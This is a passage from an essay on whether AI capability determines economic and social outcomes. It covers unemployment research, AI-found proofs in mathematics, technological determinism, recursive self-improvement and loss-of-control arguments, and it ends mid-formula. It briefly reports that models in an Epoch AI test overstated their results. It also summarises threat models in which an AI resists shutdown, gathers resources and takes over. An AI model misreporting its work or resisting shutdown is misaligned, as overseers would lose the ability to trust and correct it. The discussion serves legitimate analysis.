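The classic study of life without work comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village built around a textile mill that closed in 1929–30. In the winter of 1931–32, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld, Hans Zeisel and their colleagues studied the village's 478 families, about three quarters of which had nobody in work. They collected diaries and library records, and secretly timed people walking down the main street. The villagers did less with their free time than they had done in their evenings after work. Library loans fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had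 stopped charging. The men walked more slowly than the women, stopped more often and had trouble accounting for their days. The women, who still had households to run, kept more of their routine.

The researchers' own figures suggest that the lack of work did not cause all of this. Families they classed as "unbroken" had an average of 34 schillings a month per adult, counting each child as a fraction of an adult, while apathetic families had 19. Relief payments were small and eventually ran out, and a man could lose them for taking paid odd jobs. Marienthal is therefore poor evidence about abundance, because it shows what happened to people who lost both their work and most of their income in the middle of a depression.

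Retirement is a closer comparison, since it takes away the job and leaves a fairly secure income. Crafts reports that leisure in retirement contributes to high life satisfaction among the elderly. In 2014, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used an annual German survey of the same people to compare those who retired from a job with those who retired from unemployment. Retiring hardly changed the first group's satisfaction with life. The unemployed became noticeably more satisfied, although they had no job before or after. Hetschko and colleagues think this is because society no longer expected them to work. If that is right, part of the misery of unemployment comes from other people's expectations, and might fade if hardly anyone had to work.

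Research on how early retirement affects health gives less consistent results. A 2010 study of Austrian manual workers, by Andreas Kuhn, Jean-Philippe Wuellrich and Josef Zweimüller, used a rule that let people in some regions leave work up to three and a half years earlier than people elsewhere. Leaving early raised men's chance of dying before 67 by 2.4 percentage points, but had no such effect on women. In 2017, Hans Bloemen, Stefan Hochguertel and Jochem Zweerink studied a temporary Dutch policy that let older civil servants retire early, and found that doing so lowered men's chance of dying within five years by 2.6 percentage points. The jobs the men left and what they did next may matter more than retirement itself.

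A large American trial did the reverse and gave people money without taking away their work. From 2020 to 2023, the non-profit OpenResearch paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois, chosen at random, and $50 a month to 2,000 others. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that the larger payment reduced the share of people in the labour force by 2 percentage points and cut work by about 1.3 hours a week. Those who received it earned about $1,500 a year less than the comparison group, or 13 cents less for each extra dollar they were given. They spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else. They also felt less stressed, but only in the first year.

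Few people could retire on $12,000 a year, and everyone in the trial knew the payments would stop. So while the small drop in work is good evidence about modest payments, it is only weak evidence of how people would respond to a permanent income large enough to live on.

| Case | Income | Paid work | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marienthal | Fell sharply | Lost | Out of work in the village, employed elsewhere |
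| Retirement | Usually lower, but secure | Given up | Mostly still working |
| Cash trial | Higher for three years | Mostly kept | Mostly still working |
| Society where nobody needs to work | High and secure | Optional | Also free to stop |

The evidence gives little support to Hassabis's ranking. Millions of retired people live contentedly without jobs, so a job is not essential to a good life, at least for someone who has already had one. But the evidence has a big gap, because nobody has good data on young people who grow up knowing that no employer will ever need them.

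The two problems are also hard in different ways. Economists know how to redistribute money, but the people who would lose it may resist. Nobody knows a general way to make life meaningful, but a person can usually find a purpose without taking it from others. Status is the exception, because only a few people can be near the top. More machines cannot change that, and neither can rising incomes, as Keynes saw.

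### Ogburn's cultural lag

Even if people could live well without working, their schools, laws and habits would still date from a time when they had to work. The American sociologist William Ogburn called this kind of mismatch "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922). In his account, tools and techniques usually change first, and people suffer until the laws and customs built around the old ones catch up.

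Industrial accidents were one of his main examples. Under American law, injured workers had to prove that their employer was at fault. This was tolerable when they used simple tools, but factory machines had made serious accidents common by about 1870. States only began to pass lasting laws for automatic compensation around 1911, so for some forty years injured workers and their families bore most of the cost.

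Germany and the United States used similar machines, but Germany made accident insurance compulsory in 1884, while Mississippi, the last American state to pass a compensation law, did so in 1948. The machines help explain why every industrial society came under pressure to address workplace accidents, but not why some workers waited 64 years longer than others.

Many employers opposed compensation because it would cost them money, so "lag" can also be too kind a word. It implies that everyone is heading for the same adjustment and some are just slow. If only one adjustment is possible, capability settles the outcome and institutions affect only how long it takes. But if several are possible, what looks like delay is people choosing between them or losing a fight over them, and capability alone doesn't settle the outcome.

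### Mathematics after the proofs

Mathematics went through such an adjustment in 2026, faster than any Ogburn saw. *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026) reports that in about half a year, the common view among mathematicians went from thinking AI could not do research to thinking it could solve many smaller problems and some long-standing ones. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's model Claude. The announcement was four pages long. The formal proof is an archive of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*).

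Reading the proof at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. Mathematicians used to learn that a theorem was true largely by coming to understand why, but now a computer can establish that it is true long before anybody understands why.

A working group of mathematicians and scholars in related fields had tried to prepare for the change with the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), published on June 2 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. They want credit and responsibility to stay with human authors, who should disclose their tools and look hard for earlier work that an AI system used without citing. They also want companies to submit results for peer review instead of relying on press releases. They worried, too, that AI produces convincing but wrong proofs. Formal checking has since removed much of that danger,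 but, as the group pointed out, someone still has to check that the formal version states the intended theorem.

The worry about understanding has grown. On September 11, a week after AI solved another of the field's biggest problems, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). More than 7,000 people signed it within about a week. The medalists argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, which is understanding. A famous problem used to be useful because nobody could solve it without a new idea. Other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying the solution, until students could learn it from a textbook. Supervisors also gave students problems chiefly to develop their skills. An AI system that goes straight to the answer can skip all of this.

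Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, refused to sign the letter. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics is in crisis and that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and discovered a pattern in the differences between powers, which helped years later when he studied it properly. But some mathematicians want understanding mainly to solve problems, and he does not think their temperament is wrong.

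In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind says he thinks the idea of mathematical understanding has always changed with the methods of mathematics. Some proofs by people already run to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb, and he expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI's work in the same way. In *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans draws a comparison with library shelves, recalling how people used to come across better books next to the one they wanted. Searching online ended that, and few people now go back to the shelves for it.

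Gowers, Nguyen and the medallists all accept that AI can solve major problems. They disagree about what mathematics is for, and a better theorem prover will not resolve that. A model that explained its proofs as well as a good lecturer does might address part of the medallists' complaint, but students could still lose the practice they get from struggling with a problem.

Rules for credit show even more clearly that capability leaves much undecided. Suppose a mathematician spends a year proving a step by hand that a standard AI tool could have proved overnight. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes subtracting everything that standard tools can reproduce, so she would get no credit for the step. The Leiden group would let her keep the credit. Under Guo's rule, every new model would shrink what people can earn credit for, so capability would come close to settling what earns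 credit, but only because mathematicians had chosen that rule.

Conferences had to decide faster. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of its last two years. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* explains that the conference adopted new rules for 2027 because authors can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why it matters. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each author may submit at most five. Authors and reviewers may use AI and should disclose how. An author must also record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits.

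The limit of five did not keep the total down. STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions. If every paper needed three readers and the 99 members of the programme committee did all the reading, each member would have about 50 papers, up from 24. The video is the more interesting experiment, because it makes authors show the understanding that a correct proof used to imply. It may not work for long if people learn to talk fluently about a proof they could not have found or repaired.

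Hiring committees face the same difficulty. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) recommends guidelines from a group of theory faculty, who want departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and to test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them. He wonders why it took AI to make the field put quality above quantity. But Huiberts notes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that research funders in Germany and the Netherlands already judge applicants on a few selected papers, as does Britain's national assessment of universities. This fits badly with the idea that institutions lag behind technology, since some had a suitable rule before AI made it urgent.

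Capability settled some things in mathematics. It produced the proofs and made theorems plentiful, so a department that keeps counting papers will learn less and less about the people who wrote them. It also put mathematicians under pressure to act within months. But they still have several workable ways to assign credit and choose colleagues, and capability did not settle whether they should value a proof that nobody understands. The medallists expect the decisions of the people who control AI to largely determine whether it helps or damages their field. Many of those people work for companies, where, the Leiden group complains, mathematicians have no recognised say.

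### Does talk of meaning distract from income and power?

A sceptic could take that complaint as evidence that the dispute was never mainly about meaning. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász admits he fears for his own job, and thinks many of the public statements mix up such fears with the aims of mathematics. More generally, people with secure incomes find it easy to worry about purpose. If they persuade everyone else that the great problem of the age is spiritual, the owners of the machines may never have to discuss who owns them. Keynes is open to this charge because he imagined people eight times richer "on the average" and was willing to tolerate unjust customs about the distribution of wealth until capital had finished accumulating.

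The criticism is right about priorities. In Marienthal, the families with the least money were the most apathetic, and more income would probably have helped them sooner than advice about leisure. But lost income is not the only cause of distress. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) described grief and anger among mathematicians, and a professor with a permanent post can feel both without losing any pay.

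Purpose and power are also harder to separate than the sceptic suggests. Ruan points out that work gives people bargaining power as well as status, company and a structure for their day. Someone who loses a job can lose all of these at once, and a monthly payment doesn't replace any of them.

Keynes wanted people to share the remaining work as widely as possible. How work is shared is the economic choice that most directly affects people's sense of meaning. Suppose AI takes over a tenth of the work at a firm where a hundred people each work 40 hours a week. The firm could move everyone to 36 hours or dismiss ten people. Either choice frees 400 hours a week, but the first spreads them across a hundred people as a half-day off each, while the second leaves ten people with no work to do.

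## When might capability settle the outcome after all?

Germany's shorter working year and Mississippi's long wait for a compensation law both arose in places that were largely free to make different choices, with technologies that still required human labour and left people in charge. People who think capability will settle the outcome expect AI to end one or more of these conditions. Competition might force every country into the same arrangement, or AI might no longer require people to adapt to it. People might lose control of AI, or it might become so good at solving problems that people have nothing left to decide.

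### Heilbroner's technician and bureaucrat

Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives you a society with a feudal lord, and the steam-mill a society with an industrial capitalist. In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) split this into the claims that technology advances in a fixed order and that each stage imposes a particular kind of society.

He thought the claim about order was plausible but unproven. Several inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, and nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500. Skills matter as well as ideas. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in antiquity, but nobody could build one that could drive a factory until people could cast large iron cylinders accurately. Even James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to make the piston fit.

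Heilbroner accepted only part of the claim about society. A steam-powered factory needs workers who arrive at the same time and managers who coordinate them, whoever owns it. But the Soviet Union and capitalist countries ran much the same factories. He concluded that nobody could say whether the computer would bring "the latter-day capitalist or the commissar", only that it would bring the technician and the bureaucrat. He called this view "soft determinism", a phrase he borrowed from William James. By the same reasoning, AI might lead every rich economy to run on huge amounts of computing power without determining who owns the computers.

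Marx's example may be wrong. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie cites research by the historian Marc Bloch suggesting that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because they could collect dues more easily at a central water-mill. If so, the lords chose the machine that suited their power.

### Competition as the mechanism

If people can choose their technologies, a determinist has to explain why they would all choose the same ones. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist now at Google DeepMind, offered an explanation he called military-economic adaptationism in "On Technological Determinism" (2015). Suppose one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger. Its rivals can adopt the technology too, or refuse and gradually lose land, customers or wars to that group. Either way, the technology spreads, even if most people would have preferred a world without it.

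Historians often object that technology only opens a door and people decide whether to walk through, but Dafoe said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that it is "military economic competition that forces us through". One of his examples is farming, which spread even though it probably made the typical person less healthy for thousands of years. An arrangement "works" in this sense if it beats its rivals, even if the people living under it are worse off.

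Dafoe does not claim that competition decides everything. Researchers who study a single invention find arguments, dead ends and rival designs, while those who study centuries find steady trends in speed, energy use and social complexity. He thinks both groups can be right about the scale they study. But this limits what we can learn about AI from the theory, because a delay that looks trivial over a thousand years might last someone's whole career.

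The boldest argument that capability settles the outcome comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running into a valley, which will reach the bottom even if people put barriers in its way. It supports this with cases of people independently developing the same things. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and standing armies after more than 10,000 years of separation.

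Many countries have restricted nuclear power, which is an obvious counterexample, but Barnett and colleagues argue that a country without reactors gives up little because it can burn coal or gas instead. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and several countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Barnett and colleagues think AI is more like the weapons, because it could raise productivity in almost every kind of work. They also expect tools that merely help people to lose out to full automation, since a cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once.

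Luke Drago, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, replied to Barnett and colleagues point by point in *Technocalvinism*. He notes that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used wheels to move goods. He also points to renewable energy, which governments and investors supported for years before it could compete with coal. His most serious charge is that nothing could prove Barnett and colleagues wrong. If a society goes without some technology, they can always say that the technology offered no decisive advantage, or that not enough time has passed.

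Both sides are recruiting. Barnett and colleagues finish by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago, who co-founded the company Workshop Labs, wants talented people to build AI that helps workers instead of replacing them.

The wheel in Mesoamerica is good evidence that a society can ignore a useful invention for centuries. It is weaker evidence against Dafoe's argument, because the mechanism he describes only operates when a society faces a rival. The Aztec state fell within two years of meeting the Spanish, although Spain's local allies and smallpox contributed much to its defeat.

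### How hard competition pushes

The strength of this pressure depends on how much an adopter gains, and how soon. Suppose a country restricts AI and its economy grows at 2 per cent a year. An economy that starts at the same size and adopts AI would become twice as large in 71 years if it grew at 3 per cent, in about 14 years at 7 per cent, and in less than four at 22 per cent. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected even rapid AI progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. If they are right, a country could keep its restrictions for decades, but it might have to drop them within a few years if Barnett and colleagues are right about growth.

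The strength of this pressure also depends on international politics. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up technology adoption, because they fear attack or coercion. They found that countries adopted technology faster when power was spread among more states. Competition therefore does push countries as Dafoe describes, but a treaty between the strongest states might weaken that pressure.

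Even strong competitive pressure might settle only that countries automate, not how they share the income. Suppose two countries start at the same size and run entirely on machines that return 30 per cent a year. One reinvests everything and grows by 30 per cent a year. The other pays 18 per cent of its national income to its citizens, who spend it, so it grows by 24.6 per cent. The first will be twice as large after about 16 years. But if the first country's owners spent 18 per cent of national income on luxuries, the two would grow at the same rate. Sharing income therefore puts a country at a disadvantage only if it raises total consumption and so leaves less to invest.

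Small countries can also survive beside larger ones, as Switzerland has long done beside Germany, and the rich democracies have kept very different taxes and working hours through a century of trade and war. So the argument that competition forces countries to adopt machines would extend to how they distribute income only if AI gave adopters a large and rapid advantage, they could use it to take what others have, and generous countries grew more slowly than less generous ones. The argument would also fail if governments agreed to slow the race and kept to the agreement.

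*Are technologies inevitable?* offers a middle position, in which choices strongly affect the timing, order and details of technologies but the major ones tend to arrive eventually. Barnett and colleagues treat a delay as a failure to change anything, but if a government used the delay to buy shares for the public, its citizens would receive a different income from the same machines.

### When AI needs no new factory

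Factory owners had to rebuild around the electric motor because it only supplied power. A firm would have to do much less to adopt an AI system that could do everything a new employee does. The system could read the files, ask staff how the place works, and take over one job at a time in an office designed for people. If the firm did have to reorganise, the system could draw up the plan. On this view, the slow adoption of earlier technologies is a poor guide to how quickly firms will adopt AI, because those technologies could not help firms adopt them.

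Narayanan and Kapoor have answered this in two ways. In their original 2025 essay, they expected people's work to shift towards specifying what AI should do and checking that it does so, much as factory workers came to operate machines instead of doing the work by hand. If that happens, people will still be needed, and their involvement will still cause delays.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other answer is a concession, made in their joint article with the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario. Both sides agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until what they call strong AGI exists, but that strong AGI "developed and deployed in the near future" would not be a normal technology. This narrows Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier claim that the economic effects would be slow however fast AI methods improved. They can still expect firms and governments to deploy such a system slowly, because the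 concession covers only strong AGI that is deployed soon. But the two sides now disagree more about whether anyone will soon have a perfect artificial worker than about what it would do.

### The arithmetic of self-improvement

An artificial worker might arrive sooner if AI speeds up AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out the conditions under which that research would keep accelerating without extra researchers or computing power. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a new method reaches the same capability with half the computing power.

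Progress feeds back into research in two ways. Earlier discoveries affect how easy it is to make new ones, and better methods produce more capable AI, which then helps with the research. In a simplified notation, progress accelerates if

$$d + m \times r > 1$$

When efficiency rises by 1 per cent, it directly raises the amount of new improvement each year by $d$ per cent and raises AI capability by $m$ per cent. When capability rises by 1 per cent, research output rises by $r$ per cent.

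For example, let $d$ be 0.5, $m$ be 1 and $r$ be 0.3. The total is 0.8, so growth in efficiency slows by about 13 per cent each time efficiency doubles. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and $r$ rises to 0.6, the total is 1.1. Each doubling then takes about 7 per cent less time than the last. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into about fifteen times the length of the first, but in practice some resource would run short long before then.

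Automating all AI research is not enough to cause an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good thought in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would be. New ideas might become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration can sustain itself only if each one-point rise in Epoch AI's capabilities index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They put the gain since coding agents appeared at roughly 9 per cent per point, though they think it has been rising. That estimate relies on engineers' own reports of how much faster they work with AI. METR's 2025 trial found that developers could believe they were faster when they were slower, so the true figure could be well above or below 9 per cent.

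Even if the feedback crossed the threshold, it might not stay above it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI improves one of them until it needs almost none. Efficiency doubles and then stops rising until somebody improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. AI might also improve mainly at work a computer can score, including much of its own training, and still be poor at running a hospital. Capability would then accelerate in a narrow area without accelerating the economy.

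Their model also includes a slower route, through the economy. A company with better AI earns more and can buy more chips, so computing power does not have to stay fixed. This feedback loop makes acceleration easier to reach, but it works only as fast as companies can raise money and build data centres.

### AI research in late 2026

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), when staff gave the company's agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46 per cent unaided in October, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for serving models to users. Staff chose which tasks to hand over, so the 46 per cent figure isn't the share of OpenAI's research that AI was doing.

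Epoch AI set models a harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked them to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence that they could invent one.

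Together, these results fit the narrow kind of progress fairly well. But AI can make research more productive without inventing anything. If it runs experiments twice as fast, people may find the next method sooner.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, now thinks the feedback is strong. On November 10, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Previously, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only an even chance of one before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

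The change rests mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone is multiplying the pace by 1.7, which puts the real world five months ahead of their 2025 scenario. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The same calculation puts AI's contribution between about 1.2 and 2.4, and the lower figure would be much less alarming.

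The change was also sudden. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had shortened only slightly. These checks used other measures, so all of them could be correct. But a forecast that moves this far on one new estimate could move back on the next.

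A speed-up of 1.7 times also doesn't show that progress is feeding on itself, because a laboratory that starts using a good tool might work 1.7 times as fast from then on without accelerating further. To tell the difference, researchers would need to check whether the multiplier keeps rising as models improve, even when the laboratory adds no staff or chips.

### What a very fast takeoff would leave open

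If the forecast is right, AI will remove one bottleneck after another, including robotics, and reach every kind of work within a few years. Stalled adoption would then be unrealistic in the invented economy of a hundred people. Output would reach 300, and capability would nearly settle the size of the economy. But the ninety would still receive 54 units without a new tax and 119 with one.

For capability to settle even total output, AI would have to do slow and physical tasks, not only those whose results a computer can check. It would also have to do all of them at a lower cost than people, and governments would have to allow it. Cunningham and colleagues note that political and regulatory limits could substantially slow deployment even if the technical conditions for acceleration were met.

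The forecasters who expect the fastest progress still leave the outcome open. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has two endings based on roughly the same premises. They diverge when a small committee must decide whether to keep racing after finding signs that its most advanced AI has the wrong goals. Humanity loses control in the ending where the committee keeps racing, and survives in the one where it slows down.

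In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo discusses how the United States and China might agree to slow down, spread power widely and keep the process reversible. Even under his plan, only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. He appears to think that capability nearly settles the end of most jobs, but that people can still decide who holds power afterwards.

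### If people lose control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think most of these decisions would never come up. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone.

The argument starts with how developers make AI. Rather than writing goals into a model, they adjust billions of numbers until it behaves well in training, and they can't read from those numbers what it will pursue in new situations. Evolution similarly "trained" people to seek sugar because it supplied energy, but people went on to invent sweeteners that supply none. An AI system with unexpected aims would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any aim. If it were much more capable than people, it would succeed, and people would not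 get a second attempt at building it safely.

Loss of control would settle the outcome more completely than anything else considered so far. If it killed everyone, it would make no difference who had owned the shares or whether the constitution had guaranteed a dividend. In a milder case, people would survive but could no longer change anything important, including these arrangements.

But this would settle the outcome only if people lost control. If they kept it, all the later questions would remain. Someone who finds Yudkowsky and Soares convincing therefore has good reason to think that capability is not enough to bring prosperity.

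Their argument also depends on more than capability, because what a system can do is different from what it tends to do. If one laboratory knew how to give an AI the intended aims and another did not, they could build equally capable systems with opposite results. On this account, capability settles the outcome only when combined with ignorance about how to direct it. Yudkowsky and Soares also want governments to stop the development of superintelligence by treaty, which would make little sense if they thought, like Barnett and colleagues, that the future was already determined.

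Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the claim that intelligence leads to power. People today control far more of their surroundings than people did 10,000 years ago because they have better tools and institutions, not better brains. A clever AI system would still need access to money, machines and computers, and its owners could limit that access, monitor the system and build in ways to shut it down. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests. These predictions are useful because experiments could disprove them.

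They also doubt that competition always rewards recklessness. In self-driving cars, Waymo built a strong safety record and kept expanding, while Uber and Cruise gave up their robotaxi programmes after serious accidents. However, a car crash is easy to see and to trace to a company. A firm that gives an AI system too much access may see nothing wrong until the system has done something irreversible, and until then the firm may be beating its more careful rivals.

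Narayanan and Kapoor conceded some of this in the joint article. The two sides disagree greatly about what is likely, but they share considerable common ground about what to do. Both agreed that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of giving AI the aims its makers intend, and that AI systems must not control critical systems or make important decisions. They also agreed that it would be bad if a company secretly used AI to improve AI very rapidly, and that governments should watch for this.

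In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose control, because its feedback only makes matters worse and hardly anybody fights back. Jedlička expects people to strike and form political movements, and countries to diverge. He thinks the greatest disruption could even come before the technology, if enough people act in anticipation of it.

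He is right that a forecast without opposition is incomplete. But opponents need leverage, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose it as states and firms stop needing them. A strike, for example, puts no pressure on an employer who doesn't need the workers. Opposition is therefore most likely to matter if it starts early, and it would do little against the sudden takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

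Loss of control would settle the outcome if the AI had aims incompatible with human survival or freedom, it could overcome people and institutions defending themselves with other AI, and nobody recognised the danger in time to act. The last condition depends on people as well as on AI.

### Could AI answer the remaining questions itself?

DeepMind's founders used to describe their plan in two steps: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. If "everything else" includes how to share income and how to live, then the only question to answer is how to build intelligence, and the others are problems that people are not yet clever enough to solve.

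The best support for the view that capability settles the outcome comes from the many problems that looked social until somebody invented a way around them. In 1966 the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called such inventions "technological fixes" in "Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?" It is often easier to change people's circumstances than to persuade millions of them to change their behaviour. Engineers can remove salt from seawater instead of asking people to use less water, and build safer cars instead of teaching everyone to drive better.

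Weinberg even applied this to poverty. Marx had expected a revolution over how to distribute wealth. But mass production made so much that capitalist countries met many of the revolutionaries' aims without one, though wealth was still unfairly distributed. Very capable AI could be a much larger fix of the same kind. If machines made housing, medicine and energy almost free, people might care less about who had more.

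But Weinberg did not think technology would ever replace social engineering. He thought the hydrogen bomb had made large wars less likely by frightening governments, without making anybody more tolerant. A fix leaves the cause of the problem in place, and somebody still has to persuade people to use it. He valued fixes largely because they give slower social change time to happen.

Some disputes about AI's gains come from a lack of knowledge. Governments don't know how much a capital tax would reduce investment, and a very capable system might be able to estimate this. In the hundred-person economy, the ninety began with 58 units and the ten with 42. When output reaches 300, a clever adviser could show both groups that neither would lose if each kept at least its original amount, which would settle the division of 100 of the 300 units.

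The two groups have conflicting interests over the other 200. Each extra unit for the ninety comes from the ten, and both sides can understand this and still want the unit. More intelligence can help increase the total or move the money more cheaply, but it can't give all 200 to both sides. American employers who opposed accident compensation, for example, already understood it.

Conflicts of value are different because they can persist even when people agree about what AI can do. Gowers and the Fields medallists, for example, agree about what AI can prove but disagree about what mathematics is for. An AI adviser might help by showing people that they are mistaken about what they would enjoy, or that their opponents want less than they fear. It might even find a compromise nobody had considered. The remaining disagreement would be between well-informed people.

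AI might settle the outcome if ethics has correct answers and AI could find them, but people with the power to ignore those answers would also have to follow them. People could also agree to obey whatever an AI system decided. But they would first have to choose the system and its instructions, and the ten and the ninety would want different instructions.

The hope that intelligence will lead to the right values also conflicts with the fear of losing control to a system that has the wrong ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think a system can be brilliant and still want things that are terrible for people. If they are right, somebody has to supply good values, because intelligence does not bring them. But if great intelligence does lead to good values, their main reason for expecting disaster is much weaker.

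Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, no longer seems to rely on the second step of the plan, since he now writes that technologists should not resolve the economic and philosophical questions on their own. Even if the ten and the ninety had equally brilliant AI advisers, they would bring better arguments to the negotiations but still have 200 units to divide.

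## Do economic and political choices decide which AI is built?

In the invented economy of a hundred people, the machines need few workers because somebody chose to develop them that way. The example takes the machines as given and so puts technology first, as Leonhard does. Output triples, labour's share of income falls to 10 per cent, and people then argue over the proceeds. If engineers had built machines that also produced 300 units but left labour with 40 per cent of the income, the ninety would have received 126 units without any new tax. That is more than the 119 they get from taxing capital at 30 per cent.

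Whether such machines are possible is a technical question. Whether anyone tries to build them depends largely on who would pay for them.

### How profit steers invention

According to the theory of directed technical change, prices, taxes and market size influence what inventors work on, as well as how much they invent. John Hicks suggested an early version in 1932, arguing that when something firms need becomes expensive, people look for inventions that use less of it.

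*Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) sets out a modern version in which scientists choose between two technologies and work on the one where a new invention would earn more. An invention earns more if it helps produce something scarce, because scarce things fetch high prices, and also if it has a large market. These two forces can favour different technologies. When a warmer climate damages a crop, for example, farmers grow less of it and buy less seed, but each tonne they harvest is worth more. Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry found that seed developers shifted towards the crops most exposed to extreme heat, so the price seems to have mattered more. Market size has a strong effect on medicines, where Acemoglu and Joshua Linn estimated that a 1 per cent larger market leads to roughly 4 per cent more new non-generic drugs.

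The cleanest evidence comes from the American Civil War, when the Union navy's blockade cut British mills off from the cotton their machines were designed for, and they turned to Indian varieties. Walker Hanlon found a burst of patents for spinning machinery, which had to be adapted to the new cotton, but no similar burst for weaving machinery. The blockade had nothing to do with the state of British engineering, so it is hard to argue that spinning was due for a breakthrough anyway.

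Governments can have the same effect on purpose. After American policies expanded the market for certain vaccines, firms became 2.5 times as likely to run clinical trials of them. Carmakers facing higher fuel taxes patented more hybrid and electric technology and less petrol-engine technology. When energy prices rose, manufacturers shifted their innovation toward more efficient air conditioners, although researchers found no significant change in the overall amount of innovation.

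In all these examples, engineers had a fair idea of how to pursue either option. Demand could not have produced a chatbot in 1932, when Hicks was writing, because nobody knew how to build one.

The prices that shape a technology may also be those of countries far from where it is used. Seed companies breed crops to resist the pests of the United States and other Western countries, and those crops do worse against the pests found in poorer countries. Moscona and Sastry estimate that world farm output could be about 58 per cent higher if innovation were better matched to conditions in less developed economies. If AI follows this pattern, American and Chinese firms will design it around American and Chinese wages, and governments such as Ethiopia's will mostly choose how to use what those firms make.

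### Acemoglu's case that the market over-automates

Acemoglu thinks firms have too much incentive to replace workers. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 but could earn only $42,500 elsewhere, and a machine can do the job for $45,000. The firm saves $5,000 by buying the machine, but the worker loses $7,500, so together they are $2,500 worse off. The 15 per cent pay cut is Acemoglu's average figure for people who lose their jobs.

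He uses it to estimate how far the market's mix of inventions is from the best one for society. If the only problem is that automation has a hidden cost, $\tau$, his formula reduces to

$$\frac{\text{best ratio}}{\text{market ratio}} = (1-\tau)^{\sigma/(1-\delta\sigma)}$$

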